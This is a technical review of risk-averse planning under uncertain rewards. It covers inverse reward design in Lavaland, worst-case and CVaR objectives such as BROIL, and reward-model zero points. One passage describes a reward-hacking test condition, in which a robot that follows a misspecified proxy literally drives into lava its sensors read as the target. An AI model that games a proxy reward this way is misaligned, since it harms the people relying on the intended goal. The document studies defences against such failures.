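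In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) use the expert's behaviour only as evidence about the reward function, not as a benchmark for the agent. They keep every weight vector, with each weight between −1 and 1, under which the expert's return is within ε of the best possible return. The agent then maximises its lowest return over that set. In their example, the expert takes a top route worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both functions are consistent with the expert's choice, so the agent takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90. The objective of Syed and colleagues would keep the agent on the top route, because the bottom route does 10 worse than the expert under the first function.

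Neither method weights reward functions by how likely they are. Even if the second function had only a 1% chance of being true, which would give the top route an expected return of 99.7, Huang and colleagues' agent would still take the bottom route. The limit ε is also an abrupt cutoff. A reward function has as much influence as any other if the expert falls short by 24 under it, but no influence if she falls short by 26.

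Inverse reward design takes likelihood into account only when it samples reward functions from the posterior.

### A minimum over the path or at each step

Call the sampled weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two ways to plan for the worst of them. The whole-path rule adds up the rewards along a path ξ under each sample and then takes the lowest total:

choose ξ to maximise min over i of wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

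The per-step rule takes the lowest reward at each state sₜ along the path and then adds up those minimums:

choose ξ to maximise Σₜ ( min over i of wᵢᵀφ(sₜ) )

Suppose two sampled reward functions assign different values to lava and to marsh. A path crosses one lava square and one marsh square, and every other square is worth zero.

| | Sample A | Sample B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | −5 | +3 | −5 |
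| Marsh | +3 | −5 | −5 |
| Both squares together | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The whole-path rule scores the path −2, because that is the total under either sample. The per-step rule uses sample A for the lava and sample B for the marsh, which gives −10. If a detour around both squares scores −4, a robot using the whole-path rule drives straight across, while one using the per-step rule takes the detour.

The per-step score is never higher than the whole-path score, since a sum of minimums is at most the minimum of the sums. The gap grows with the length of the path. A path over ten squares of lava and ten of marsh scores −100 by the per-step rule and −20 by the whole-path rule.

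The per-step rule is much easier to compute. It gives each square a fixed reward, the lowest that any sample assigns to it, so an ordinary planning algorithm can find the best path. The whole-path rule can't give squares fixed rewards, because the effect of a square depends on what the robot has already crossed. After crossing lava, the robot's total reward is −5 under sample A and +3 under sample B. Crossing a square of marsh next brings both totals to −2, which raises the worst case by 3. If the robot had crossed nothing before the marsh, the same square would have lowered the worst case from 0 to −5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to the linear program of Syed and colleagues as a way to solve the whole-path problem.

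That linear program can return a policy that chooses its path at random. Suppose one route to the target crosses only lava and another crosses only marsh, and each has a worst case of −5. A robot that tosses a coin between them has an expected return of −1 under both samples, so the coin toss scores higher in the linear program. But on any one trip the robot still crosses either the lava or the marsh and loses 5 under one of the samples, so the coin toss improves the score without making the trip safer. The per-step rule never gains from random choices, because it produces an ordinary planning problem, which always has a best policy without them.

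Which rule is more sensible depends on how the unknown rewards are related. The true reward is a single function, so it can agree with sample A about lava and disagree with it about marsh only if some third candidate does the same. If the designer knows that exactly one of the two terrains is dangerous, samples A and B are the only possibilities and the detour wastes 2. If the two weights are independent, there is a real chance that both are −5, which neither sample includes. Huang and colleagues write that inverse reward design plans "maybe too pessimistically", and this would be true of the per-step rule when exactly one terrain is known to be dangerous.

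### The maps and the four conditions

Lavaland is a grid of target, dirt, grass and lava squares on which a robot moves in four directions. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, keeping off the grass and avoiding lava. The designer writes her proxy for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, which keeps the ratio of dirt to grass the same.

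Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled the maps from a distribution that favours matching neighbouring squares and penalises departures from the intended percentages. Lava therefore tends to lie in patches, and the amount of lava varies little between maps.

In two of the four conditions, the robot has a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call these proofs of concept, because a real designer who forgot about lava would not have built a lava detector. The first of these two conditions tests for side effects, meaning harm from something the designer left out. The proxy trades path length against time on the grass, and the training map gives no evidence about the lava weight.

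The second experiment tests for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The robot has two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target, which gives six features. On the training map the sensors always agree. On the test map, the first sensor reads lava as grass and the second reads it as the target. A robot that follows the proxy reward literally may therefore drive to the lava as if it were the target.

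A small calculation shows how inference helps here. Write g₁ and g₂ for the weights that the two sensors' grass indicators receive, and t₁ and t₂ for the weights on their target indicators. Since the sensors agree throughout training, the proxy is evidence only about the sums g₁ + g₂ and t₁ + t₂. Suppose these sums are −1 and +10. A square of lava scores g₁ + t₂, which training leaves open:

| Sampled weights | g₁ | g₂ | t₁ | t₂ | Real target | Lava |
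|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first sensor | −1 | 0 | +10 | 0 | +10 | −1 |
| All on the second sensor | 0 | −1 | 0 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Offsetting weights | −6 | +5 | +14 | −4 | +10 | −10 |

The real target is worth +10 under every sample, while lava is worth +10 under only one. A robot that plans cautiously therefore drives to the target, where both sensors agree. It treats lava as a hazard on the way there only if the samples include one with offsetting weights, as in the third row. With only the first two samples, the worst score for lava is −1, the same as for grass, so the robot would still cross lava when that saved enough time.

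### Terrain the robot cannot name

The other two conditions remove the indicators. Each type of terrain, including lava, has its own bell-curve distribution over 50 numbers, and the robot observes one draw from it for each square, as a rough model of raw sensor data. The robot is not told that lava exists as a category. The designer intends a reward of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

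In the raw-observation condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, fitted a linear regression to predict each example's reward from the 50 numbers, and used the fitted weights as the proxy. Three kinds of terrain give little information about 50 weights, so many other weight vectors would give these terrains similar rewards. These vectors give lava different rewards, because its typical readings lie in a direction that the training examples hardly cover. Some penalise lava heavily, even though they have no separate weight for it.

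In the classifier condition, the designer trains a classifier to label each square as target, dirt or grass, then assigns one of the three rewards to each label. The classifier has no label for lava, so it gives every lava square one of those three labels.

| Condition | What the robot observes | How the proxy was set |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, lava included | At random |
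| Reward hacking | Two sensors with three indicators each | At random |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square | Regression on 1,000 examples |
| Classifier features | 50 numbers per square | Rewards attached to the classifier's labels |

In every condition, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that follows the proxy literally with two robots that use inverse reward design. One estimates the normalising constant from sampled proxies, and the other uses the maximum-entropy approximation. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot's path touched lava.

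### Contact with lava

Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in both proof-of-concept conditions. The results with raw observations were essentially the same, even though the robot had no indicator for lava. With classifier features, every method did considerably worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the contact rates only in a bar chart without printed values. They also don't report how many runs each bar represents or how many weight vectors the planner sampled.

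The chart's vertical axis goes up to only about 0.4 for the two proof-of-concept conditions, so even the literal robot missed the lava in most runs. A robot indifferent to lava would do roughly as well. If lava were scattered independently over 5% of the squares, a ten-square path chosen without regard to it would touch lava about 40% of the time, and less often if the lava came in patches. The random choice of proxy probably matters too. If negative lava weights were as common as positive ones among the random proxies, about half the literal robots would, by luck, have had a reason to avoid lava.

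The classifier made the task harder for the literal robot because a single bad label is enough to lead the robot wrong. Suppose each lava square independently has a 10% chance of being labeled "target". On a map with five lava squares, there is a 41% chance that at least one is labeled a target. With twenty, the chance is 88%. A regression on raw observations also gives lava an arbitrary score, but its errors are less likely to match the exact reward of a target.

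It also made the inference harder. The candidate rewards are weighted sums of the 50 raw numbers, but the behaviour to be explained comes from planning with the classifier's labels. A label changes abruptly when an observation crosses a boundary, and no weighted sum of the raw numbers can reproduce such a jump. The inference therefore has to find weights that approximate the labelled rewards reasonably well and also estimate how uncertain those weights are. With raw observations, the proxy is itself a weighted sum, so finding suitable weights is easy.

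The robot could avoid lava in the classifier condition only because it kept the raw observations. If it had kept only the three labels, a lava square labelled as dirt would have had the same features as a dirt square. Every sampled reward function would then have given both squares the same reward, so the robot could not have distinguished them by being cautious about the reward.

### Why the per-step minimum did better

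The robots in the main experiment used only one of the two planning rules. Before that experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared planners on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks. They combined each rule with three choices of reference reward, the reward against which the planner measures each sample's scores. The choice of rule made the largest difference, and the per-step minimum was much more robust.

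They suspect the small sample is the cause. The per-step rule needs one sample with a bad weight for lava, another with a bad weight for marsh, and so on, but the whole-path rule needs a single sample in which all of these weights are bad. Suppose each sampled vector has a 10% chance of giving any one unfamiliar terrain a very bad weight, independently of the others, and the planner draws twenty vectors. The table shows how often the draw would meet each rule's requirement.

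| Unfamiliar terrains on the path | Per-step rule | Whole-path rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | 77% | 18% |
| 3 | 68% | 2% |

The two rules can perform differently in Lavaland, even though it has only one unfamiliar terrain and the first row might suggest they should do equally well. This is because the samples also disagree about familiar ground. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava and six of dirt, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt.

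| | Lava weight | Dirt weight | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample C | −10 | −1 | −16 | −10 |
| Sample D | 0 | −2 | −12 | −20 |
| Whole-path minimum | | | −16 | −20 |
| Per-step minimum | −10 | −2 | −22 | −20 |

The whole-path rule sends the robot across the lava. Sample C gives the shortcut a low score, but sample D gives the detour an even lower one, because it penalizes each step on dirt and gives lava a weight of zero. The per-step rule sends the robot around the lava. If the planner had also drawn a sample with a lava weight of −10 and a dirt weight of −2, the whole-path scores would have been −22 for the shortcut and −20 for the detour, and both rules would have chosen the detour.

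In this explanation, the per-step rule does better because it makes up for poor sampling. It builds a pessimistic reward function from parts of different samples, including combinations that were never drawn. With enough samples from a posterior in which the weights are independent, the whole-path rule would cover the same combinations. The explanation remains a hypothesis because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not vary the number of samples. A simple test would be to increase that number and see whether the gap between the two rules shrinks, as it should if the explanation is right.

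Huang and colleagues' method supports the idea indirectly. Their agent also takes a minimum over whole policies, but it searches the entire set of consistent reward functions. If that set contains a reward function with several bad weights together, the search can always find it, so the method doesn't depend on happening to sample one.

A longer list of samples also tends to make the planner more cautious under both rules, because the lowest value in a sample tends to fall as the sample grows. If the lava weight follows a bell curve, the lowest of twenty draws is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of a thousand is about 3.2 below it. Two planners with the same posterior can therefore take different routes only because one drew more samples. The paper doesn't report the sample size, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

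### Weaknesses of the design

Contact with lava is an incomplete measure of success, because a robot that stayed on one patch of dirt would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show example paths on which the cautious robot goes round the lava and reaches the target, so the method doesn't always make the robot freeze. But they don't report how often the robot reached the target, how long its paths were, or how much true reward it earned, any of which would have shown what it gave up to avoid lava.

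The same gap affects the choice between the two planning rules. The per-step rule is more cautious by construction. The preliminary comparison probably also counted only contact with lava, so it would not have penalized the per-step rule for any needless detours. The whole-path rule might have done better on a measure that included progress to the target.

In the preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested six planners, combining two rules with three reference rewards, and chose the one that performed best on the side-effect and reward-hacking tasks. They then reported the main results on the same two kinds of task. Part of the winner's lead in such a comparison is usually luck, so the reported results are probably somewhat better than a fresh test would give. They disclose this procedure, and the per-step rule's advantage was large enough that luck is unlikely to account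 for all of it. The two conditions with 50-dimensional observations are better evidence because the planner was not selected on them.

The experiment compared the cautious robots only with the literal robot. The cautious robots infer a posterior over reward functions and plan for the worst reward function sampled from it, while the literal robot does neither. Including a robot that planned for the average of the same posterior would have shown how much of the benefit comes from caution.

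Another useful rival would have been a robot with no reward inference that simply refuses to enter unfamiliar squares. In the side-effect condition, it could avoid all the lava by rejecting any square with an indicator that never lit up in training. It could do the same under reward hacking by rejecting squares on which the sensors disagree. Inverse reward design has a possible advantage over such a filter, since it can weigh the risk of an unfamiliar square against the cost of going round it. Lavaland gave it no chance to show this, because the only new terrain was always harmful and the outcome ignored the length of the detour. (A pot of gold would have looked just as suspicious as the lava.)

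The experiments involved no human designer. The proxy rewards were drawn at random, or came from a fixed list of rewards and a regression. One conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper thought the experiments most needed improvement, and wanted to see the method tested on a realistic task with a reward function obtained from a person. Another asked what the error bars on the results chart meant, and the published version does not explain them.

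These weaknesses limit what the experiment can show about how useful the robots are. They matter less for the narrower claim that a robot can infer from a lava-free training map that its score for lava is unreliable. The raw-observation condition supports that claim most strongly, because there the designer had neither a penalty nor a feature for lava.

### Later tests of the same idea

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Lavaland. The closest independent evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested their own method on a similar task. An expert policy covered a 10×10 grid with four kinds of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50×50 grid that added a fifth. They compared their method with an agent that had the correct rewards for the four familiar terrains and a random reward for the fifth.

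The worst-case agent never entered the fifth terrain. It also divided its path among the other four in nearly the same proportions as the expert. A robot that stood still could not have done that, so this result answers part of the objection to Lavaland. When moves had random outcomes, the agent stayed farther from the unknown terrain, because walking beside it now carried a risk of slipping in.

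The worst-case agent avoids the fifth terrain completely because it plans as if that terrain had a weight of −1, the lowest that Huang and colleagues allowed. The expert never encountered the terrain, so her behaviour is consistent with any weight for it between −1 and 1. The agent would enter it only if every way round were at least as bad.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment shows an agent becoming less cautious when it gets more evidence. The task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. They added a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow one to the right, with unknown rewards for passing either. One expert had practised with only the blue block and kept to the right. An agent that learned from this expert alone stayed in a narrow range near the centre, away from both blocks. A second expert had practised with only the yellow block and also moved to the right, past it. An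 agent that learned from both experts ranged further to the right, because the second expert's behaviour had ruled out the reward functions that made the yellow block dangerous.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) reused the per-step idea in a 12×12 gridworld with walls and several goals. Its evidence comes from a person's answers to questions about reward functions, so it is a new method and cannot confirm the Lavaland figures. It does include some of the comparisons that Lavaland lacked. One planner maximises the average reward under the same posterior, and another is given the true reward. The difference between the cautious planner and the one given the true reward measures how much reward is lost through caution.

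Liampas also tried scoring each square by its average reward across the samples minus a multiple of the variance. This rule can be more cautious than taking the minimum, because unusually high rewards increase the variance just as unusually low ones do. If a square's reward is 0 in half the samples and +10 in the other half, the minimum is 0. The average is 5 and the variance is 25, so with a multiple of one the square scores −20. A robot using this rule would take a long detour around ground that isn't harmful in any sample.

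## Balancing average and worst-case return with linear programming

The worst-case planner of the Lavaland experiments responds only to the lowest sampled reward, however unlikely that reward is. BROIL replaces the minimum with a weighted sum of average return and CVaR. If X is a policy's return, which varies with the sampled reward function, Brown and colleagues look for the policy that maximises

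λ E[X] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[X]

The agent maximizes only the average return at λ = 1, which means planning for the posterior mean, and only the CVaR at λ = 0. Values in between balance the two, and the right balance depends on the application. A car that detects an unknown object in the road should treat it as a hazard, whereas a vacuuming robot can reasonably risk crossing an unfamiliar floor pattern. Even the car should give the average some weight, because ignoring it can make the car so absurdly cautious that, for example, it never merges onto a busy highway.

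An agent can be very cautious even when λ is close to 1. In the earlier example of the uncertain patch, entering has a mean of +5 and a CVaR of −500 at α = 0.95, while going round scores 0. The agent enters only if 5λ is greater than 500(1 − λ), which requires λ above 0.99, so it stays out at λ = 0.9. The switching point depends on how large the tail losses are compared with the average gain, which makes λ hard to choose before seeing the returns. Brown and colleagues solve the problem for many values of λ and plot the average return and CVaR of each solution, so that a person can choose among the available trade-offs.

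*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) proves a connection between this objective and the older game against an opponent. The paper covers uncertain dynamics and uses λ for the weight on CVaR, but the algebra carries over. In BROIL's notation, the objective equals the lowest average return that an opponent can produce by reweighting the samples, where each sample's new weight must lie between λ and (1 − λα)/(1 − α) times its posterior probability. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0.5, those limits are 0.5 and 10.5. With 2,000 equally likely samples, the opponent can then raise the worst 100 from 5% of the total weight to 52.5%, whereas the opponent in worst-case planning can put all the weight on one sample.

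### Building the linear program

The program's main variables are the state-action occupancies u(s, a), the same discounted visit counts that Syed and colleagues used. The occupancies must satisfy one flow constraint for each state s′:

Σₐ u(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a) u(s, a), with every u(s, a) ≥ 0

The left side counts visits to s′, and the right side adds the probability of starting there to the discounted arrivals. Every policy produces occupancies that satisfy these equations, and every solution corresponds to a policy, so a search over u covers all policies, including randomised ones.

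Each sampled reward function assigns one number to every state-action pair. If the column vector rᵢ holds these numbers for sample i, the return under that sample is rᵢᵀu. The matrix R has the N vectors as its columns, so Rᵀu lists all N returns. The same occupancies u apply to every sample because occupancies, like feature counts, don't depend on which reward is true.

The average return is already a weighted sum of the variables. CVaR needs more work, because its formula contains the shortfall below a threshold σ, and a shortfall has a kink at zero. The standard remedy is to make σ a variable and add one shortfall variable zᵢ per sample, with two constraints:

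zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢᵀu and zᵢ ≥ 0

If pᵢ is the posterior probability of sample i, usually 1/N, the whole program is

maximise λ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢᵀu + (1 − λ) ( σ − Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α) )

over u, σ and z, subject to the flow constraints and the two shortfall constraints. Since the objective subtracts the zᵢ, the solver pushes each one down until it meets the larger of its two lower bounds, which is exactly the shortfall.

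Most solvers minimise, so the standard form reverses every sign in the objective:

minimise −λ Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢᵀu − (1 − λ) σ + (1 − λ) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ / (1 − α)

In the appendix of Brown and colleagues' paper, the last term of the objective has a minus sign. This would reward large shortfalls, so for any λ below 1 a solver could increase the zᵢ without limit and never reach an optimum. The main text has the correct sign, and the program as printed in the appendix can't have produced the published policies, so this is probably only a misprint.

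The final step turns occupancies back into a policy:

π(a | s) = u(s, a) / Σₐ′ u(s, a′)

If the solution assigns occupancies of 6 and 2 to the two actions in a state, the agent takes the first action 75% of the time. The agent never reaches a state with zero occupancy, so its action there doesn't matter.

### Why CVaR is easier to optimise than VaR

Suppose there are three equally likely reward functions and two policies, A and B. The third row shows the results of choosing between A and B with a fair coin toss. VaR and CVaR are calculated at α = 2/3, so the tail is the worst third.

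| Policy | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| B | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Coin toss | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The CVaR of a mixture is never lower than the same mixture of the CVaRs. CVaR is therefore concave in the occupancies, so any local maximum is also a global maximum, and a solver that keeps improving will reach the best policy. VaR dips between A and B, so a search that only moves uphill can get stuck at a lower peak.

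VaR is difficult to optimize because it ignores the size of the losses in the tail, so the planner has to choose which samples to disregard. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.95, it can disregard any 100 of them, and there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose those 100. Many problems with that many combinations can be solved efficiently, but this one is NP-hard in general. Brown and colleagues cite Delage and Mannor (2010), *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, for the proof.

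VaR can, however, be maximised efficiently when the uncertain rewards follow a Gaussian distribution and α is above one half. It then equals a policy's mean return minus a multiple of the standard deviation, which standard solvers can handle. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, built on this case and argued that VaR can be the better measure when data are scarce. They tested how often a decision maker with 1,000 samples per action picks the better of two actions when rewards have heavy tails. Ranking by VaR was more accurate than ranking by CVaR, and its lead grew as the tails became heavier, because a CVaR estimate depends on a few extreme draws. A conference reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper was also not convinced that CVaR was the best choice. But although VaR estimates are more stable because they ignore those extreme draws, this also makes VaR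 a poor guide to catastrophes.

Two of the reviewers raised a more serious problem, that the method depends on the posterior being right. Ruan and colleagues address this by planning for the worst distribution within a distance θ of the estimated one. For the average return, this amounts to subtracting θ times the length of the occupancy vector. The total occupancy is fixed at 1/(1 − γ), so the penalty is largest for policies that keep returning to a few state-action pairs. It protects against a bad estimate for any one of those pairs, but it treats familiar and unfamiliar pairs alike.

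One alternative to BROIL combines the worst-case mean with a worst-case VaR. In tests on randomly generated problems and on machine replacement, with 100 to 500 reward samples, it achieved better percentile returns than BROIL. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the tests scored every policy by its mean and VaR, while BROIL optimises CVaR. The result is still a reason for caution when fitting a policy to a few hundred samples.

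### Randomised policies and what they hedge

BROIL often returns a policy that chooses at random. Take two routes and two equally likely reward functions, each of which scores a different route −10 and the other 0:

| Policy | Return if reward 1 is true | Return if reward 2 is true | CVaR at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route A | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Always route B | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Half and half | −5 | −5 | −5 |

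All three policies have an average return of −5, so the mixture scores highest for any λ below 1. In the linear program, u is 0.5 for each route, σ is −5, and both shortfalls are zero.

Like the earlier coin toss between lava and marsh, the mixture doesn't make any individual trip safer. Whichever reward is true, the robot takes the bad route half the time, so it has the same one-half chance of losing 10 as if it always took route A. The mixture has a better CVaR only because BROIL averages returns over the coin toss before applying CVaR. If BROIL applied CVaR to the return of the actual trip, all three policies would score −10.

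Over repeated trips, the mixture can be a hedge. After 100 trips with a fresh coin toss each time, the robot has lost about 500 under either reward, whereas a robot that always takes the same route has lost either 1,000 or nothing. This assumes that losses add up and the robot survives them. If the bad route destroys the robot, the mixture is much worse than a fixed route. After five trips, the probability of destruction is 97% for the mixture, compared with 50% for the fixed route. The hazards that motivate risk-averse planning are often irreversible in this way.

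Decision theorists disagree about whether a coin toss should count as a hedge. BROIL's formulation treats it as one. Someone who thinks of the toss as happening first, however, expects to end up with either route A or route B, each of which has a CVaR of −10. In *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, Akita and Nakamura (2025) give axioms for a decision maker who avoids randomising beforehand because it increases the number of uncertain events that matter to her without hedging anything.

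Deterministic policies also have practical advantages. Lobo and colleagues point out that randomising treatment outside a medical trial may be unethical, and that a randomised policy is harder to reproduce, evaluate and diagnose. But ruling out randomisation can make planning much harder. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) studied a related model in which only a limited number of states can have rewards that differ from their expected values. Earlier work had shown how to compute the best randomised policy efficiently in this model, whereas finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even if only one final reward can differ.

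The randomness in BROIL's solution is limited. Counting the linear program's constraints shows that it always has an optimal solution with fewer extra actions, beyond one per state, than samples whose return exactly equals σ. In the two-route example, both samples tie at −5, which allows one extra action.

### The machine-replacement study

Brown and colleagues' first experiment with BROIL used a standard problem about a factory with many machines. Each machine ages through four states. In each state, the factory can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing, which risks damage. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution, and the cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low average and a long tail of high costs. The tail grows as the machine ages. The discount factor is 0.95, and a machine is equally likely to start in any of the four states.

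There are no demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions directly from these distributions. They set α to 0.99 and solved the program for different values of λ.

- At λ = 1, the factory never replaces anything, because doing nothing is cheaper on average.
- As λ falls, it sometimes replaces parts, with probabilities that depend on the machine's age.
- At λ = 0, it replaces parts some of the time in states 2 and 3 and always in state 4.

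The risk-averse policies had much shorter tails of bad returns and only slightly lower average returns. Brown and colleagues plot this tradeoff as a curve but don't report the numerical values.

Randomising is sensible here because the factory has a large number of machines that share the same unknown costs. Replacing parts with probability 0.3 means replacing them in about 30% of the machines at that age, so the factory's return is close to the expected return under whichever cost function is true. A single robot making one trip has no other runs to average over, so its return can be far from the expected return.

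At α = 0.99, CVaR in this experiment depends on only the worst 20 of the 2,000 samples. A CVaR computed from samples is too high on average, because its threshold is chosen to maximise the value on those same samples. Choosing the policy on them too adds to the optimism, since the policy is fitted to those 20 reward functions and not to others that might have been drawn. Brown and colleagues report no check on fresh samples, although one would have taken little computation in a problem with four states. One reviewer asked how errors in MCMC sampling would affect the optimised policy. This experiment provides no evidence on that, because the samples came directly from known distributions.

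The study shows that λ works as intended when the distribution is correct. It provides little evidence about unspecified hazards, because the experimenters specified the risk of damage themselves. A second experiment, on a small grid with an ambiguous demonstration, tests inference and planning together.

### Run time

Brown and colleagues also solved the program for a 60×60 gridworld (3,600 states) in an average of 119.34 seconds on a laptop, using SciPy's standard solver. They compare this with two hours for an earlier CVaR planner on a grid of similar size. That planner solved a different problem, handling chance events under a known reward function, so the comparison mainly shows that planning is easier when the uncertainty is in the rewards.

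The 119 seconds cover only the robust planning, which starts from a finished list of reward functions. Sampling that list with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning can easily take longer than the planning. One reviewer thought this did not justify small experiments, because a hand-written distribution over rewards would have been enough to test the planner on large problems.

The program has one occupancy variable for each state-action pair. With four actions, the 60×60 grid needs 14,400 of them, plus one shortfall variable per sample. If every sample has its own reward for every pair, the rewards for 2,000 samples form a matrix of 28.8 million numbers. If rewards are linear in the features, the program can be much smaller, because it can compute the policy's feature counts once and multiply them by each sample's weights.

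That saving does not reduce the number of states. A robot arm with seven joints, each divided into 20 positions, has 1.28 billion configurations before counting speeds. Another reviewer raised this objection and asked for a version that replaces the table of occupancies with a policy with adjustable parameters. Javed and colleagues built one a year later.

### When the dynamics are uncertain too

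BROIL assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world. If the transition probabilities are also uncertain, the linear program breaks down. The same policy then visits different states under each sampled model, so each model needs its own occupancies, and the program has to force all of them to come from one policy. Those constraints multiply the policy's probabilities by the visits to each state, and a linear program can't multiply two variables. Lobo and colleagues show that maximising the same mixture of mean and CVaR is NP-hard in this setting. They offer an exact method for deterministic policies on small problems and an approximation for larger ones. (Papers call such mixtures "soft-robust", but *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns that the term has several meanings.)

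One way to regain an efficient method is to apply CVaR at every step instead of once to the whole return. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) defines the value of a state as the best CVaR, over the posterior, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Ordinary dynamic programming then works, and a deterministic policy is always good enough. The pessimism shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves it.

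Calculating CVaR at each step has a drawback similar to that of the per-step minimum in Lavaland. It treats the unknown dynamics as if they were drawn afresh at every step, although one set of dynamics is true throughout. Lobo and colleagues give the example of chemotherapy, where a patient's current state reveals how she responds to the drug. A planner that models her response as changing at every step can't use that information, and it tends to be more cautious than necessary.

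The other way is to adjust the policy's parameters gradually. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) does this with CVaR over a posterior on the dynamics. With a fixed dataset, the method is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes stop helping, which may not be the best policy. Wang, Lin and Zhou tested it on Frozen Lake, a small benchmark in which an agent crosses slippery ice. The table gives the average loss in the true environment over 50 repetitions, where lower is better.

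| Planning method | 5 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate of the dynamics | 37.06 | 33.34 |
| Average over the posterior | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 32.85 | 32.74 |
| Best possible with known dynamics | 32.50 | 32.50 |

With five observations, the most cautious planner also had the lowest average loss, whereas caution always lowers average return on the machine-replacement curve. These results are compatible because the two experiments measure different averages. Brown and colleagues averaged over the same distribution that the planner used, and no policy can beat the risk-neutral one on that measure. Wang and colleagues measured loss under the true dynamics, which a posterior built from five observations describes poorly. A cautious policy probably relied less on the errors in that posterior. By 50 observations,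 the three posterior-based planners were almost equal.

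## What a return is compared with

Worst-case planning and CVaR both compare returns across reward functions, so they treat a return of 4 under one sampled reward function as better than a return of 2 under another. This comparison makes sense only if zero means the same thing under both, and the evidence used to infer the reward functions rarely establishes that.

Suppose two actions have the following scores under two equally likely reward functions, A and B. The lower rows show the same scores after subtracting action 2's score under each reward function.

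| | Reward A | Reward B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Action 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1, after subtraction | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Action 2, after subtraction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Action 1 is better than action 2 by 3 under reward A and worse by 1 under reward B, both before and after the subtraction. An agent that knew the true reward would therefore act the same way on either set of scores. An agent that maximises the average picks action 1 both times, but the worst-case planner switches from action 1 to action 2.

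Adding a constant cᵢ to every return under sample i changes every policy's average return by the mean of the cᵢ, so the ranking by average stays the same. Worst-case returns can change by different amounts, because different policies can have their lowest returns under different samples. The right constants can make the worst-case rule select any policy that no other policy beats under every sample. Subtracting that policy's own return under each sample gives it a score of zero under every sample, and every other policy then has a minimum of zero or less.

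CVaR has the same weakness, and giving some weight to the average only reduces it. At α = 0.5, the tail in the example is one of the two reward functions, so CVaR equals the worst case. BROIL picks action 1 at every λ with the original scores, but after the subtraction it picks action 1 only if λ is above 0.5.

This assumes that the constant is the same for every policy. A bonus on every step satisfies the assumption if all paths have the same number of steps. If the agent can end the task early, the bonus gives it an incentive to keep going, and even a risk-neutral agent may respond.

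### Why the zero is arbitrary

While building the planner for Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that a worst-case planner's behavior can depend on where a feature's zero is set, which is usually a convention. An engineer may give dirt its own indicator or represent it by the absence of all the others, in which case dirt is worth zero under every sampled reward function. Shifting the features on the training map leaves the posterior in their method unchanged, but shifting them on the test map can change the planner's choice.

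The same ambiguity affects reward models, which score a language model's responses to prompts. Developers often train them on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes no comparison, so the zero level is arbitrary for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that the minimum or median score across several reward models is meaningless if each model's scores include a different constant.

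One way to set the zero point of the scores is to add a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty is smallest when one score is as far above zero as the other is below it, so the reference becomes roughly the average response that people compared. According to *Poolwise* (2026), training on numerical ratings also sets the zero point, because a shifted score no longer matches the rating.

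In an older version of the problem from decision theory, a person picks a row of a payoff table without knowing which column applies. The TU Delft lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) list "bonus invariance" among the axioms for a good rule. This axiom requires that adding a constant to every entry in one column not change the choice, and the worst-case rule violates it.

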